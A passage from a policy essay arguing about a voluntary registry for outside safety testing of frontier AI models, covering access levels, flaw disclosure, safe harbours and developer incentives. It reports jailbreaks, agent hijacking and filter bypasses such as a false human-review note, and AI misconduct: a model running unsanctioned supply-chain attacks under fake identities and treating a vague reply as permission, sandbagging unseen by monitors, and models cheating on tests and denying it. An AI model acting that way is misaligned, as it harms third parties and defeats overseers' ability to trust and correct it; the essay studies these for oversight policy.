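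Charnock and colleagues also treat information and time as kinds of access, and combine them with access to the model into three levels. Access Level 1 is black-box access with basic information, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a list of safeguards. They think it might suit minor updates. Level 2 adds grey-box access and a detailed account of the developer's own tests, for models clearly more capable than earlier ones. Level 3 is white-box access with full internal reports, for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. Testers would get at least 20 working days at Levels 1 and 2, and more at Level 3.

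Testers often get less time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most such tests, but external testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. A week is too short even for Level 1. In one to three weeks, testers can mostly run tests they already have and find obvious problems, but they rarely have time to design a new test or repeat one that failed. Deeper access saves some time, because testers who can see probabilities need fewer samples, but learning to use it takes time too.

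Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer Level 2 now. Developers would keep the model on their own servers, give testers temporary accounts that log what they do, and borrow other precautions from industries that already admit outside inspectors. This seems right, since developers have already offered most parts of Level 2 to somebody. The case for Level 3 is weaker. Researchers have shown the value of white-box methods on open-weight models, but as of January 2026 no external tester had tried them on a closed one, and a leak would harm the developer far more than at Level 2.

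Ahmad and colleagues sort access by stage of development instead. Testing an early version without safeguards can influence how OpenAI trains the model, but the results may be out of date by release. Testing the finished product shows the protections that users will encounter, including account monitoring, but by then people are already using it. An access agreement therefore has to specify the depth of access and the version the group will get. Fennmark's promise to leave build 3.2-0107 unchanged during the test matters because, without it, the group could spend its last week checking results from a model that no longer exists.

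### Running the test

Once the testers have joined, Fennmark has to equip them. OpenAI gives its testers a description of the model and its safeguards, instructions, and an interface. Direct programming access lets them send thousands of prompts automatically, while the consumer product shows what ordinary users would see. Some campaigns use a platform that displays several answers side by side. Testers usually record each prompt and answer, the type of problem, how serious it is, and how they judged its seriousness.

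OpenAI then tries to turn the findings into automatic tests. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the red-teamers' own. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model that wrote the image requests had refused forbidden prompts or rewritten them enough. OpenAI can reuse these tests on later versions, which gets more use out of a few weeks of expensive human work.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming takes a lot of money and staff time, and that its results become outdated as models change. They add that it can harm people who spend their days looking at disturbing material, and that a written record of a successful attack can help an attacker. They also expect that as models improve, testers will need more expertise to judge how dangerous an answer is. This is a serious problem for the biology group, because someone without laboratory experience can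 see that Orrin 3 produced a detailed protocol but can't tell whether it would work.

Even after approving a test, the developer can hinder it by capping the number of prompts, taking three days to answer a technical question, or letting an automatic system suspend the group's accounts for doing what the agreement allows. The contact named in the entry therefore needs the authority to fix such problems as well as to approve the test.

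### Report, repair, retest and publication

The group sends its findings to Fennmark on 5 February. This is simple if they concern only Orrin 3, but a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, and then the group has to find out whom else to tell and in what form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting faults in AI. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most didn't ask for details that developers need, such as which version the tester used and how they accessed it. The paper found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

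Software security has dealt with similar problems for about 30 years through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw to the maker and tells the public only after the maker has had time to fix it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposed an equivalent for AI that would cover more than security holes. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by a broader group, extended the idea. It called for a standard report form with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes that cover every kind of flaw and protect the people who report them, and a way to send each report to everyone it affects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could use tags to send reports to the right recipients. Meta, for instance, would subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to anything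 about cybersecurity.

FLARE-AI is a working attempt at this. A tester answers six required questions, can add more detail, and chooses which developers, agencies and databases receive the report. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports by default, because a collection of unfixed faults would attract attackers. A registry would lose that protection if the registrar held descriptions of unfixed faults, as in the sample entry. It could instead record only that a fault exists, with its date and severity, and leave the details of how to trigger it with the developer and the group that found it.

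Fennmark alone decides on repairs, and it has 15 working days between the end of the test and the planned release, which may not be enough. OpenAI told bounty hunters in 2024 that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. A developer under pressure will probably add a filter and release on time. A voluntary registrar couldn't stop the release, but it could note in the public entry that the model went on sale with an unrepaired serious fault.

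A retest then shows whether the repair worked. It is easily skipped because by then the agreement has expired and the testers have moved on to other work, so the agreement should set aside a few days for it. The testers also need to try new attacks, since the old prompts may fail only because the developer blocked those prompts. Even a good result can mislead. In the sample entry, the way round Orrin 3's biology filter is described as "nearly closed" because only 1 rewording in 200 still worked after the repair. If that is the true rate and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 rewordings has about a 39% chance of getting through at least once.

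When testers can publish depends on what the two sides agreed. Fennmark lets testers publish 30 days after they report, which here means 7 March, almost a week after the release. The first customers would have to decide without the group's findings unless the registrar posted a summary earlier. Other companies commit to less. In 2024 OpenAI aimed to authorise disclosure within 90 days, the usual period in software security. Anthropic, in its security bounty policy of May 2026, asks researchers to tell nobody else about a fault until it gives written permission, and sets no deadline for doing so. A slow company could hold back a report indefinitely under such a rule. The registry's standard contract should let testers publish on a fixed date unless the registrar agrees to a delay.

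### Testing without an invitation

Most people who might find something wrong with Orrin 3 will never sign an access agreement. They will test the public version from an ordinary account, which the developer's terms of service may forbid. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They also noted that companies could sue researchers under two American laws, one on computer misuse and one on copyright protection. These risks probably led people to avoid the most sensitive subjects or to test only models they could download.

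They proposed a two-part safe harbour for models already on the market. In the legal part, a developer promises not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its disclosure rules, which typically include respecting other users' privacy and keeping a fault confidential for a set time. The promise is worth little if the company is the only judge of good faith. In the technical part, which deals with account suspensions, the developer either lets an independent body approve researchers in advance or offers an open appeals process, and it restores accounts it wrongly suspended. Neither part protects a researcher from criminal charges, which only a government can rule out.

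Developers have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading a draft. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer with comprehensive protections. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026), a standard promise that its customers can adopt. The statement closely follows the legal part of the proposal. A company that adopts it promises to exempt good-faith research from its terms of service, not to sue the researcher, and to speak up for the researcher if someone else sues. The statement includes no appeals process for suspended accounts.

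Anthropic runs its security bounty through HackerOne, but its May 2026 policy doesn't include the new AI promise. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, a practice criticised in the 2024 proposal. The programme doesn't cover jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), though people can report them by email. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems, such as attacks that hijack someone's AI agent at least half the time. It also excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns. Meta may go further, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits it with bounties that cover catastrophic risks. Overall, though, uninvited researchers have the least protection when they test whether a model will help someone cause serious harm.

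A registry could change this with little effort by making a safe harbour a condition of listing. The safe harbour would cover people in any country, including those the registrar has never heard of. Nobody would need to vet them, because they would have only the same access as any other customer.

### Three ways to run it

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* sets out six requirements for outside scrutiny, under the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. A "searching attitude" means trying to find new problems as well as running standard tests, which a developer can learn to pass, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. On resources, the paper recommends at least six months of scrutiny before a frontier model's release, which is the time GPT-4 got and much longer than Fennmark's four weeks.

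A registry's design matters most for the independence of testing. The paper divides independence into decisions that a developer must partly give up: who the testers are and who pays them, what they may examine and how, what access they get, and what happens to their results. A registry could leave these decisions with the developer or transfer them to the registrar.

| | Directory | Clearing house | Testing registrar |
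|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Publishes entries and contacts | Vets testers, assigns them to models and handles contracts | Tests listed models with its own staff |
| Who chooses the testers | Developer | Registrar, perhaps with a developer's veto | Registrar |
| Who controls access | Developer | Developer, within standard terms | Developer, by agreement with one body |
| Who releases results | Developer and tester, by contract | Registrar, under common rules | Registrar |
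| Main cost | A few staff to check entries | Vetting, legal work and testers' fees | Specialists, computing and high security |
| Where power collects | With developers | With whoever approves testers | With one institution |

A directory could start almost at once. It would save the biology group some searching, but Fennmark could still ignore the group's application, pick a friendlier team or suppress the report. Small and unknown groups would gain least, because theirs are the emails developers don't answer.

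A clearing house would deal with much of that. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar system, in which developers let universities or non-profits approve researchers. Each of these bodies would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Longpre and colleagues cite a precedent from social media, where the University of Michigan acted as go-between for researchers who wanted Meta's user data. They also recognised that a company could agree to work with only a handful of partners and leave out its critics. A registrar could guard against this by assigning testers from a common pool and paying them from a fund supported by all listed developers, so that testers need not please one company to get their next job. But the registrar could have favourites too, and any group it rejected would lose access to every listed model.

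If the registrar tests models itself, its costs rise steeply. For example, testing 15 models a year for four kinds of danger, with five people on each test for 20 working days, would take 15 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 6,000 working days. That is about 27 people working full-time, not counting the time needed to design tests, write reports and check repairs. Testing two major versions of each model a year would double it. For comparison, Britain gave the taskforce that later became AISI £100 million in 2023. By doing its own testing, the registrar would build up experience and could run identical tests on rival models, which separate teams rarely do.

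The larger objection to a testing registrar is that everyone would depend on one team's judgement. If its biologists missed something, they would probably miss it in all 15 models. The registrar would also be reporting on its own work, and its offices would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted access to the world's most capable models. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* recommends several competing teams for this kind of work, which a clearing house can arrange more easily than a testing registrar can.

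A clearing house therefore looks like the best of the three, though probably not the one to start with. Developers have little reason to let an untested body choose who examines their models. A directory with a standard contract and a required safe harbour would require much less of them. Its record of who applied, who got in and how long each repair took would show whether developers were using their control fairly.

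## What a shared registry would add to present testing

The case for a registry depends on four claims:

1. Outsiders find faults that developers miss.
2. Outsiders now reach too few models, and reach them too late.
3. One shared list would widen access more cheaply than separate agreements.
4. Developers would act on the findings.

A registry is worth having only if it lets outside testers examine models they can't reach now, or makes their access faster or cheaper. Outsiders already test frontier models without one, so the usefulness of their work doesn't show that a registry is needed.

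### Faults that developers missed

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and use a computer on someone's behalf. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI, got early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which uses planted text to give an agent new instructions, and succeeded about half the time. This could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Since people were already using the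 product, OpenAI's own tests must have missed the flaws.

AISI staff worked on a narrower problem from May to August 2025, attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on a whole class of forbidden requests. OpenAI gave them prototypes of the safeguards, a version of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also stopped its systems from banning their accounts. The staff filed more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which described mistakes in the product's settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. By the end they could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have caught a real attacker before they found one.

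Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar cases involving the filters on its Claude models. Government testers got past an early filter by adding a false note that a human had already done a review. They also found a way to encode harmful exchanges, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of only blocking that method.

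The two companies published these accounts on the same day and chose what to include, so they aren't a fair sample of outside tests. But AISI welcomed both, and the repairs are specific enough to be convincing.

Rival developers can also act as outside testers. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put a developer's instructions above a user's, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or schemed. Both Claude models scored perfectly on one test of keeping a password secret, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On hard factual questions the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish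 joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 was the most robust model in Anthropic's tests, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

This is weaker evidence than the government tests, because OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. The exercise did show how much a result depends on the tester's tools. Red-teamers had designed some of OpenAI's prompts to beat OpenAI's own models, which probably made Claude look better by comparison. In one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

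The best recent case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had presented it as the company's most aligned model to date. OpenAI had set very hard hacking exercises and placed decoy targets nearby to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra attacked them in none.

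AISI also tested Astra before its release, and its results put the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise given to each model, in which other language models simulated everything it could interact with. The testers turned off the filters that normally block hacking and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people rely on. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra carried out a full attack on a project outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

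In a typical run, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project and created fake identities to submit it for review. Sometimes other fake accounts added supportive comments. Astra often asked for permission first, got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in some runs treated that as permission. After AISI told it more plainly that anything unlisted was out of bounds, full attacks on the ten scenarios most likely to provoke one fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

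OpenAI and AISI could both be right, because they gave the model different opportunities to exceed its instructions. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's results would have thought Astra much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to do so. A second team with different ideas about what to try was useful, even though OpenAI had tested for this kind of fault.

Large numbers of testers also help. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, describes a public contest run by the testing company Gray Swan in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. That is unsurprising with an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, but few developers could recruit such a varied group of testers for every release.

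### Which models outsiders reach, and when

Nobody has to publish a list of who tested which model, so anyone who wants to know has to piece it together from company posts and news stories. These are some of the better-documented cases:

| Model | Outside testing before release | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | AISI and CAISI, on the misuse filters | Repeated access to several versions |
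| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 (2025) | External testers | About a week |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (July and August 2025) | AISI, on biological safeguards; CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent | Two to three months for AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | American organisations only | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | AISI, on hacking; Gray Swan, on hijacking attacks | Unclear |

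All of these models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a few testers do most of the work. Anthropic names AISI, CAISI and the non-profit METR as its outside evaluators. For Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds Gray Swan. Other developers may arrange more outside testing than they publicise. A registry would at least make that testing visible, and an entry with nothing under "external testing" would also be informative.

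Testers can also lose access to a developer's models. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the model, which Anthropic designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, was the company's first to bypass the institute before release. Kelly reported a second such case within the month. The institute had years of experience with Anthropic's models but no right to test the next one.

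The public often gets results later than the testers do. AISI published its findings on Astra's supply-chain attacks 25 days after the model went on sale, and the results of a harder hacking test took longer. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 1 December, describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both versions of Astra got through it, and by then customers had been using the older one for almost three months. AISI had tested frontier models for two years before it published its first overall analysis, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. OpenAI may well have heard about Astra's results much earlier, but a hospital or bank deciding whether to use the model could not take them into account until they were published. Adding a dated summary to a registry entry would help and take little effort.

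A registry would do less to relieve the shortage of testers. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people, which was not part of the task. It paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened internet controls and set up live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that most testing could resume around 1 October. With a registry, a developer could have looked for another qualified team in the meantime. But there are probably few such teams, and a registry would not create more.

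The registry would add least for open-weight models, because testers can already get them without permission. These models are close enough to the frontier to be worth testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind it, depending on the ability. But testers still need permission before release, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues want developers to check what a model could do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm before they release the weights. An open-weight developer that joined the registry would therefore be useful mainly in the few weeks before release.

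### What a hub would save

Suppose 8 developers each want to work with the same 10 testing institutes. If each pair signs its own agreement, they need 8 × 10 = 80 agreements. If everyone signs once with a central registrar, they need 8 + 10 = 18. With the registrar, a ninth developer would sign one agreement instead of 10.

This is the most attractive argument for a shared scheme, but the figure of 80 assumes that every institute wants to test every developer's models. If each institute worked with only two developers, there would be 20 agreements without the hub, compared with 18 with it. OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and CAISI, which appear in most of the cases above, would need four agreements with or without the hub. The hub becomes worthwhile once many more institutes want access to many more developers.

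The number of agreements is also a poor measure of the work involved. If each took 10 working days to negotiate, the total would be 800 days without the hub and 180 with it. A developer would probably take longer to negotiate a contract that admits testers it has never met, but the hub would still save time if each of its contracts took up to 44 days.

A standard contract used by everyone would save most of that time without a central body to vet anyone, provided each pair could sign it in three days. The 80 agreements would then take 240 days, close to the hub's 180.

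Developers may also sign with the hub and still have to negotiate the details of every test. The most productive tests so far needed a lot of this kind of coordination. OpenAI built special configurations for AISI in response to its findings, and the two teams met roughly once a week. Anthropic communicated daily with the government testers at critical times. Both companies say long collaborations can find problems that single tests miss.

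Suppose this work takes five days for each of the 80 pairs in every round of testing. It then takes 400 days per round, with or without the hub. With one round a year, the hub cuts the total from 1,200 days to 580, or by about half. With three rounds, it cuts the total from 2,000 days to 1,380, or by less than a third. Developers now update their models often, so the smaller reduction is more realistic.

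Testing many models at once with little effort seems possible when everyone uses much the same set-up. The Gray Swan contest tested 13 models in one event. After its exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI said the tests had been fairly straightforward to run and that more standard tools would make the next round easier. The exchange used models already on the market, through the ordinary programming interface, which is the easiest kind of access to share. A registry could therefore make basic tests of many models much easier, but it would save little of the long, close work that found the most serious faults.

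### Whether developers act on the findings

Developers fix the problems outsiders find, at least in the cases they describe, and sometimes go further. Before ChatGPT Agent launched, 16 outside red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to extract dangerous information from it. They showed that it could pull together published research on creating and modifying biological threats. OpenAI responded by classing the product as "High capability" for biological and chemical risk, VentureBeat reported. It also fixed 16 critical vulnerabilities that red-teamers had found before launch.

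Fixes sometimes go unverified. According to Digital Today, a red team in AISI's assessment of GPT-5.5 needed about six hours to find a way round the model's safeguards, after which every malicious prompt it had prepared got a dangerous answer. OpenAI issued a patch, but a configuration problem prevented a final check that the safeguards worked. A registry would be good at catching such gaps, because the model's entry could list the fault as open until someone completed the retest.

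Examples of an outside test delaying a release are much harder to find. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in 2026 and paused some training for two weeks, but no outside tester had asked for the delay. OpenAI attributes these decisions to its own assessment of Astra's hacking ability and to an earlier accident in which agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

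Governments have held models back more directly. In summer 2026, the US Department of Commerce raised concerns that people could bypass the guardrails on Anthropic's models, and the Trump administration banned their export. It later restored access, as Jones recounts. The government had legal power over the models that a voluntary registrar would lack.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to shape, notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. So testing can change the form of a release. But there is no established way for anyone to check a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. A public note of an unrepaired fault could embarrass the developer, which may be enough to prompt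 an inexpensive repair but probably not a costly delay.

### How much a test can prove

Finding a dangerous ability in a test is good evidence that the model has it, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or money. Results also depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of rounds of attack they try and the tools the model can use. Some researchers doubt that red-teaming gives repeatable results at all.

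More testers would help with these problems because different teams make different mistakes. They would help less with another problem in the same report. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues already call this kind of behaviour a major challenge for safety testing in practice.

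When OpenAI pushed Astra to do worse on tests than it could, the model did so without its monitors noticing, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which those monitors read, and less likely to write down anything incriminating. These findings come largely from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can do this, not that it does so unprompted. Even so, testers who rely on the model's written reasoning now have less reason to trust it.

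Models also cheat on tests in more ordinary ways. When AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks in 2026, all five cheated, and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating can therefore make a model look more capable than it is, just as deliberate underperformance can hide what it can do.

Recognising a test could make a model look more dangerous too, because an agent that believes nothing is real has less reason to hold back. AISI says that Astra may have spotted the simulation, and that this may explain some of its attacks. But in the August accident, the people and systems were real, and the researchers were unsure when the agent understood this or how far it thought it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*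 (2026). If a model can mistake the real world for a test, its bad behaviour in a simulation still matters, even if it recognised the simulation.

Some simple arithmetic shows how far extra testers would help. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and each team has an independent 50% chance of missing it. Five teams would all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.5^5 ≈ 0.03). Now add a 30% chance that the model recognises tests and hides the ability from everybody. The chance that all five miss it becomes

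0.3 + 0.7 × 0.03 ≈ 0.32

and fifty more teams would barely lower it. The percentages are invented, but the same thing happens with any fault that fools every team in the same way. A registry that sent more people to run similar tests would mostly reduce the 3%. To reduce the 30%, testers would have to examine the model's internal states, which is the access developers are least ready to give, or study how it behaves in real use after release.

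## Why developers would join or stay out

Because registries are voluntary, each developer will weigh the benefits of listing a model against the drawbacks.

### What a developer would gain

The clearest gain for developers is expert help, which would be free to them if governments or foundations paid the testers. At the staffing assumed earlier for a testing registrar, testing one model takes 400 working days, or nearly two years of one specialist's time. The testers would also bring skills that are hard to hire, such as laboratory experience with viruses. OpenAI and Anthropic already get this kind of help from AISI and CAISI, so a registry would offer most to developers whose models few outsiders test now.

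Listing a model could also improve its developer's reputation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or dealings with regulators. But people would need to be able to distinguish developers that give testers real access from those that register and then ignore testers' emails.

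Buyers and insurers might also favor listed models. A bank that has to justify its choice of model could ask suppliers for a registry number, and an insurer could charge less to cover a listed model. No such registry exists yet, so a developer deciding today would have to guess whether either would happen.

Developers may also hope that a working voluntary scheme will keep stricter laws away. In September 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, six companies signed a safety pledge at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the pledge as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which President Trump opposes. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presumably preferred a pledge to a law. He had started thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before the signing,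 according to the source for *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026).

A voluntary registry might make mandatory registration more likely, because lawmakers would find it easier to make an existing registry compulsory than to build one from nothing.

### What a developer would pay

Delay is the drawback developers will probably notice first. Fennmark, the invented company in the sample entry, has to leave its new version unchanged for 20 working days and then needs time to fix any problems the testers find. Much of this can overlap with other release preparations, so a test that finds nothing may cause no delay. The risk is that testers find something serious three weeks before the launch, while a rival is about to release its own model.

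Testing also takes staff time. OpenAI, for example, held regular meetings with AISI, and the engineers who can answer testers' questions are often the ones finishing the model. A company with a large safety team can spare a few engineers more easily than a company of 50 people can. Testers may also learn details about the model that would be useful to a rival.

American developers may worry most about creating a written record that other people can use against them in court. Suppose Fennmark's registry entry shows that testers reported a serious way around the biology filter on 5 February, and that Fennmark began selling the model on 1 March without fixing it. If somebody uses that flaw to hurt people, the entry is good evidence that Fennmark knew about it.

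Duball reports that OpenAI already faces one such lawsuit, a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face, and that Anthropic has warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Duball also cites a New York Times story, based on company emails, about security concerns that OpenAI staff had raised months before the break-in. Internal warnings can evidently become public without a registry, so listing a model adds less risk than it seems to. A dated record of quick repairs could even help a developer defend itself. But a cautious company lawyer will probably give more weight to the chance that a registry entry hurts the company in court than to this possible benefit.

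### Leaving it to the others

Developers that stay out of a registry still get some of the benefit if testing prevents a disaster or persuades lawmakers that they needn't act.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to list a model. In arbitrary units, a developer that lists loses 3 through delay, staff time and legal risk, after subtracting private gains such as free expertise. Each listing also gives both developers 2, because accidents become rarer and the public trusts AI more. If both list, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only A lists, A gets 2 − 3 = −1 and B gets 2.

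| | B lists | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A lists | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| A stays out | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each deciding whether to list a model in the registry. Each listing gives both developers a benefit of 2, but the developer that lists also loses 3. Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it stays out, and the same is true for B. So both stay out and get nothing, although each would get 1 if both listed, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

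A reward of 1.5 for listing reverses the result:

| | B lists | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A lists | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.5, B gets 2 |
| A stays out | A gets 2, B gets 0.5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Listing is now better by 0.5 whatever the other developer does. Any reward above 1 would be enough, however many developers there are. With eight, each listing produces 8 × 2 = 16 for the industry at a cost of 3, but the developer that lists still receives only 2.

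Someone outside the registry has to reward developers for joining, because a voluntary registrar can't tax companies that haven't joined. Buyers, insurers and governments are the obvious candidates. A threat can also persuade developers to join. A developer that cares only about average outcomes would find a 10% chance of losing 15 for staying out as persuasive as a reward of 1.5 for joining.

The registrar could also reserve some benefits for members, such as early warnings about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Suppose 1.5 of the 2 that each listing produces goes only to developers that have listed. If B lists, A now gets 1 by listing and 0.5 by staying out, so A does better by listing. But if B stays out, A still gets −1 by listing and 0 by staying out. Each developer would therefore join if it expected the other to. This is a good reason to open a registry with several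 developers at once, or to let each sign on condition that the others do.

Developers also have more reason to list their models because they face the same choice at every release. Suppose there are no rewards or reserved benefits, but each developer lists only for as long as the other does. Dropping out brings a payoff of 2 once and nothing afterwards, while staying in brings 1 every time. A developer should stay if it values each round more than half as much as the one before. This only works if each developer can see whether the other's entries are honest.

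The example assumes that developers are alike, that they know the costs and benefits, and that a listing leads to real testing. It also assumes that the private gains are too small to cover the costs, which isn't true for everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly let government institutes test their models though no law required it, so at least some testing must be worth it to them. A registry could start with developers like these, but it would need rewards to attract those that don't already invite testers.

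### Which developers would stay silent

Customers may take a developer's absence from the registry as a bad sign. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) showed that this kind of inference can push almost everyone to disclose, as long as disclosure is free and nobody can lie.

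Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each developer's payoff equals the score outsiders believe it has. If nobody discloses, outsiders assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by revealing its score. The developers that remain silent then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 now want to disclose too. This continues until only the worst developer has no reason to disclose.

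Boyan Jovanovic, in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), and Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), added a cost. For Verrecchia it was the damage a firm suffers when rivals learn something useful, which is close to what AI developers fear. Call the cost c, and let t be the score at which a developer is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Everyone below t stays silent, so outsiders give silent developers a score of t/2. A developer at t gets t − c if it discloses, so

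t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If the cost of disclosure is c = 0.2, developers with safety scores below 0.4 stay silent, so the least safe 40% are missing. Outsiders give each of them a score of 0.2. A developer with a score of 0.3 is better off silent because disclosing would leave it with only 0.1 after subtracting that cost, while one with a score of 0.5 would keep 0.3 and so discloses. Halving the cost to 0.1 would halve the missing share to 20%, and at a cost of 0.5 or more nobody would disclose.

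If outsiders care less about safety, more developers stay silent. Suppose customers mostly want a cheap and capable model, so each point of perceived safety earns a developer only half as much. The condition becomes 0.5t − c = 0.25t, so t = 4c, and with c still at 0.2, the share of developers who stay silent rises from 40% to 80%.

The example also suggests why an industry might oppose a registry that most of its members would join. Without a registry, outsiders rate every developer at 0.5. With one, only developers with scores above 0.7 end up with more than that after 0.2 is deducted for listing. So 60% of developers would list, but only 30% would be better off with the registry. The other 30% would list to avoid being mistaken for the worst developers.

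All this depends on the strong assumptions that developers know exactly how safe their models are, can't lie about it, and all face the same cost. It also assumes that outsiders know the range of scores, know that a silent developer has something to report, and draw the right conclusion from its silence. In practice, a developer may not know how safe its model is, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest, and the least safe developers may face the highest cost because their entries would look worst in court.

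Outsiders are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that silence is less damaging when a firm may have nothing to disclose. An unlisted developer could claim that its model falls below the registry's threshold, and outsiders often couldn't check. In the laboratory games reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players weren't suspicious enough of people who withheld information.

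The registrar could reduce this problem by publishing which developers it had invited and how each had replied. Customers would then know that a missing developer had refused, though not why.

### What companies did after signing

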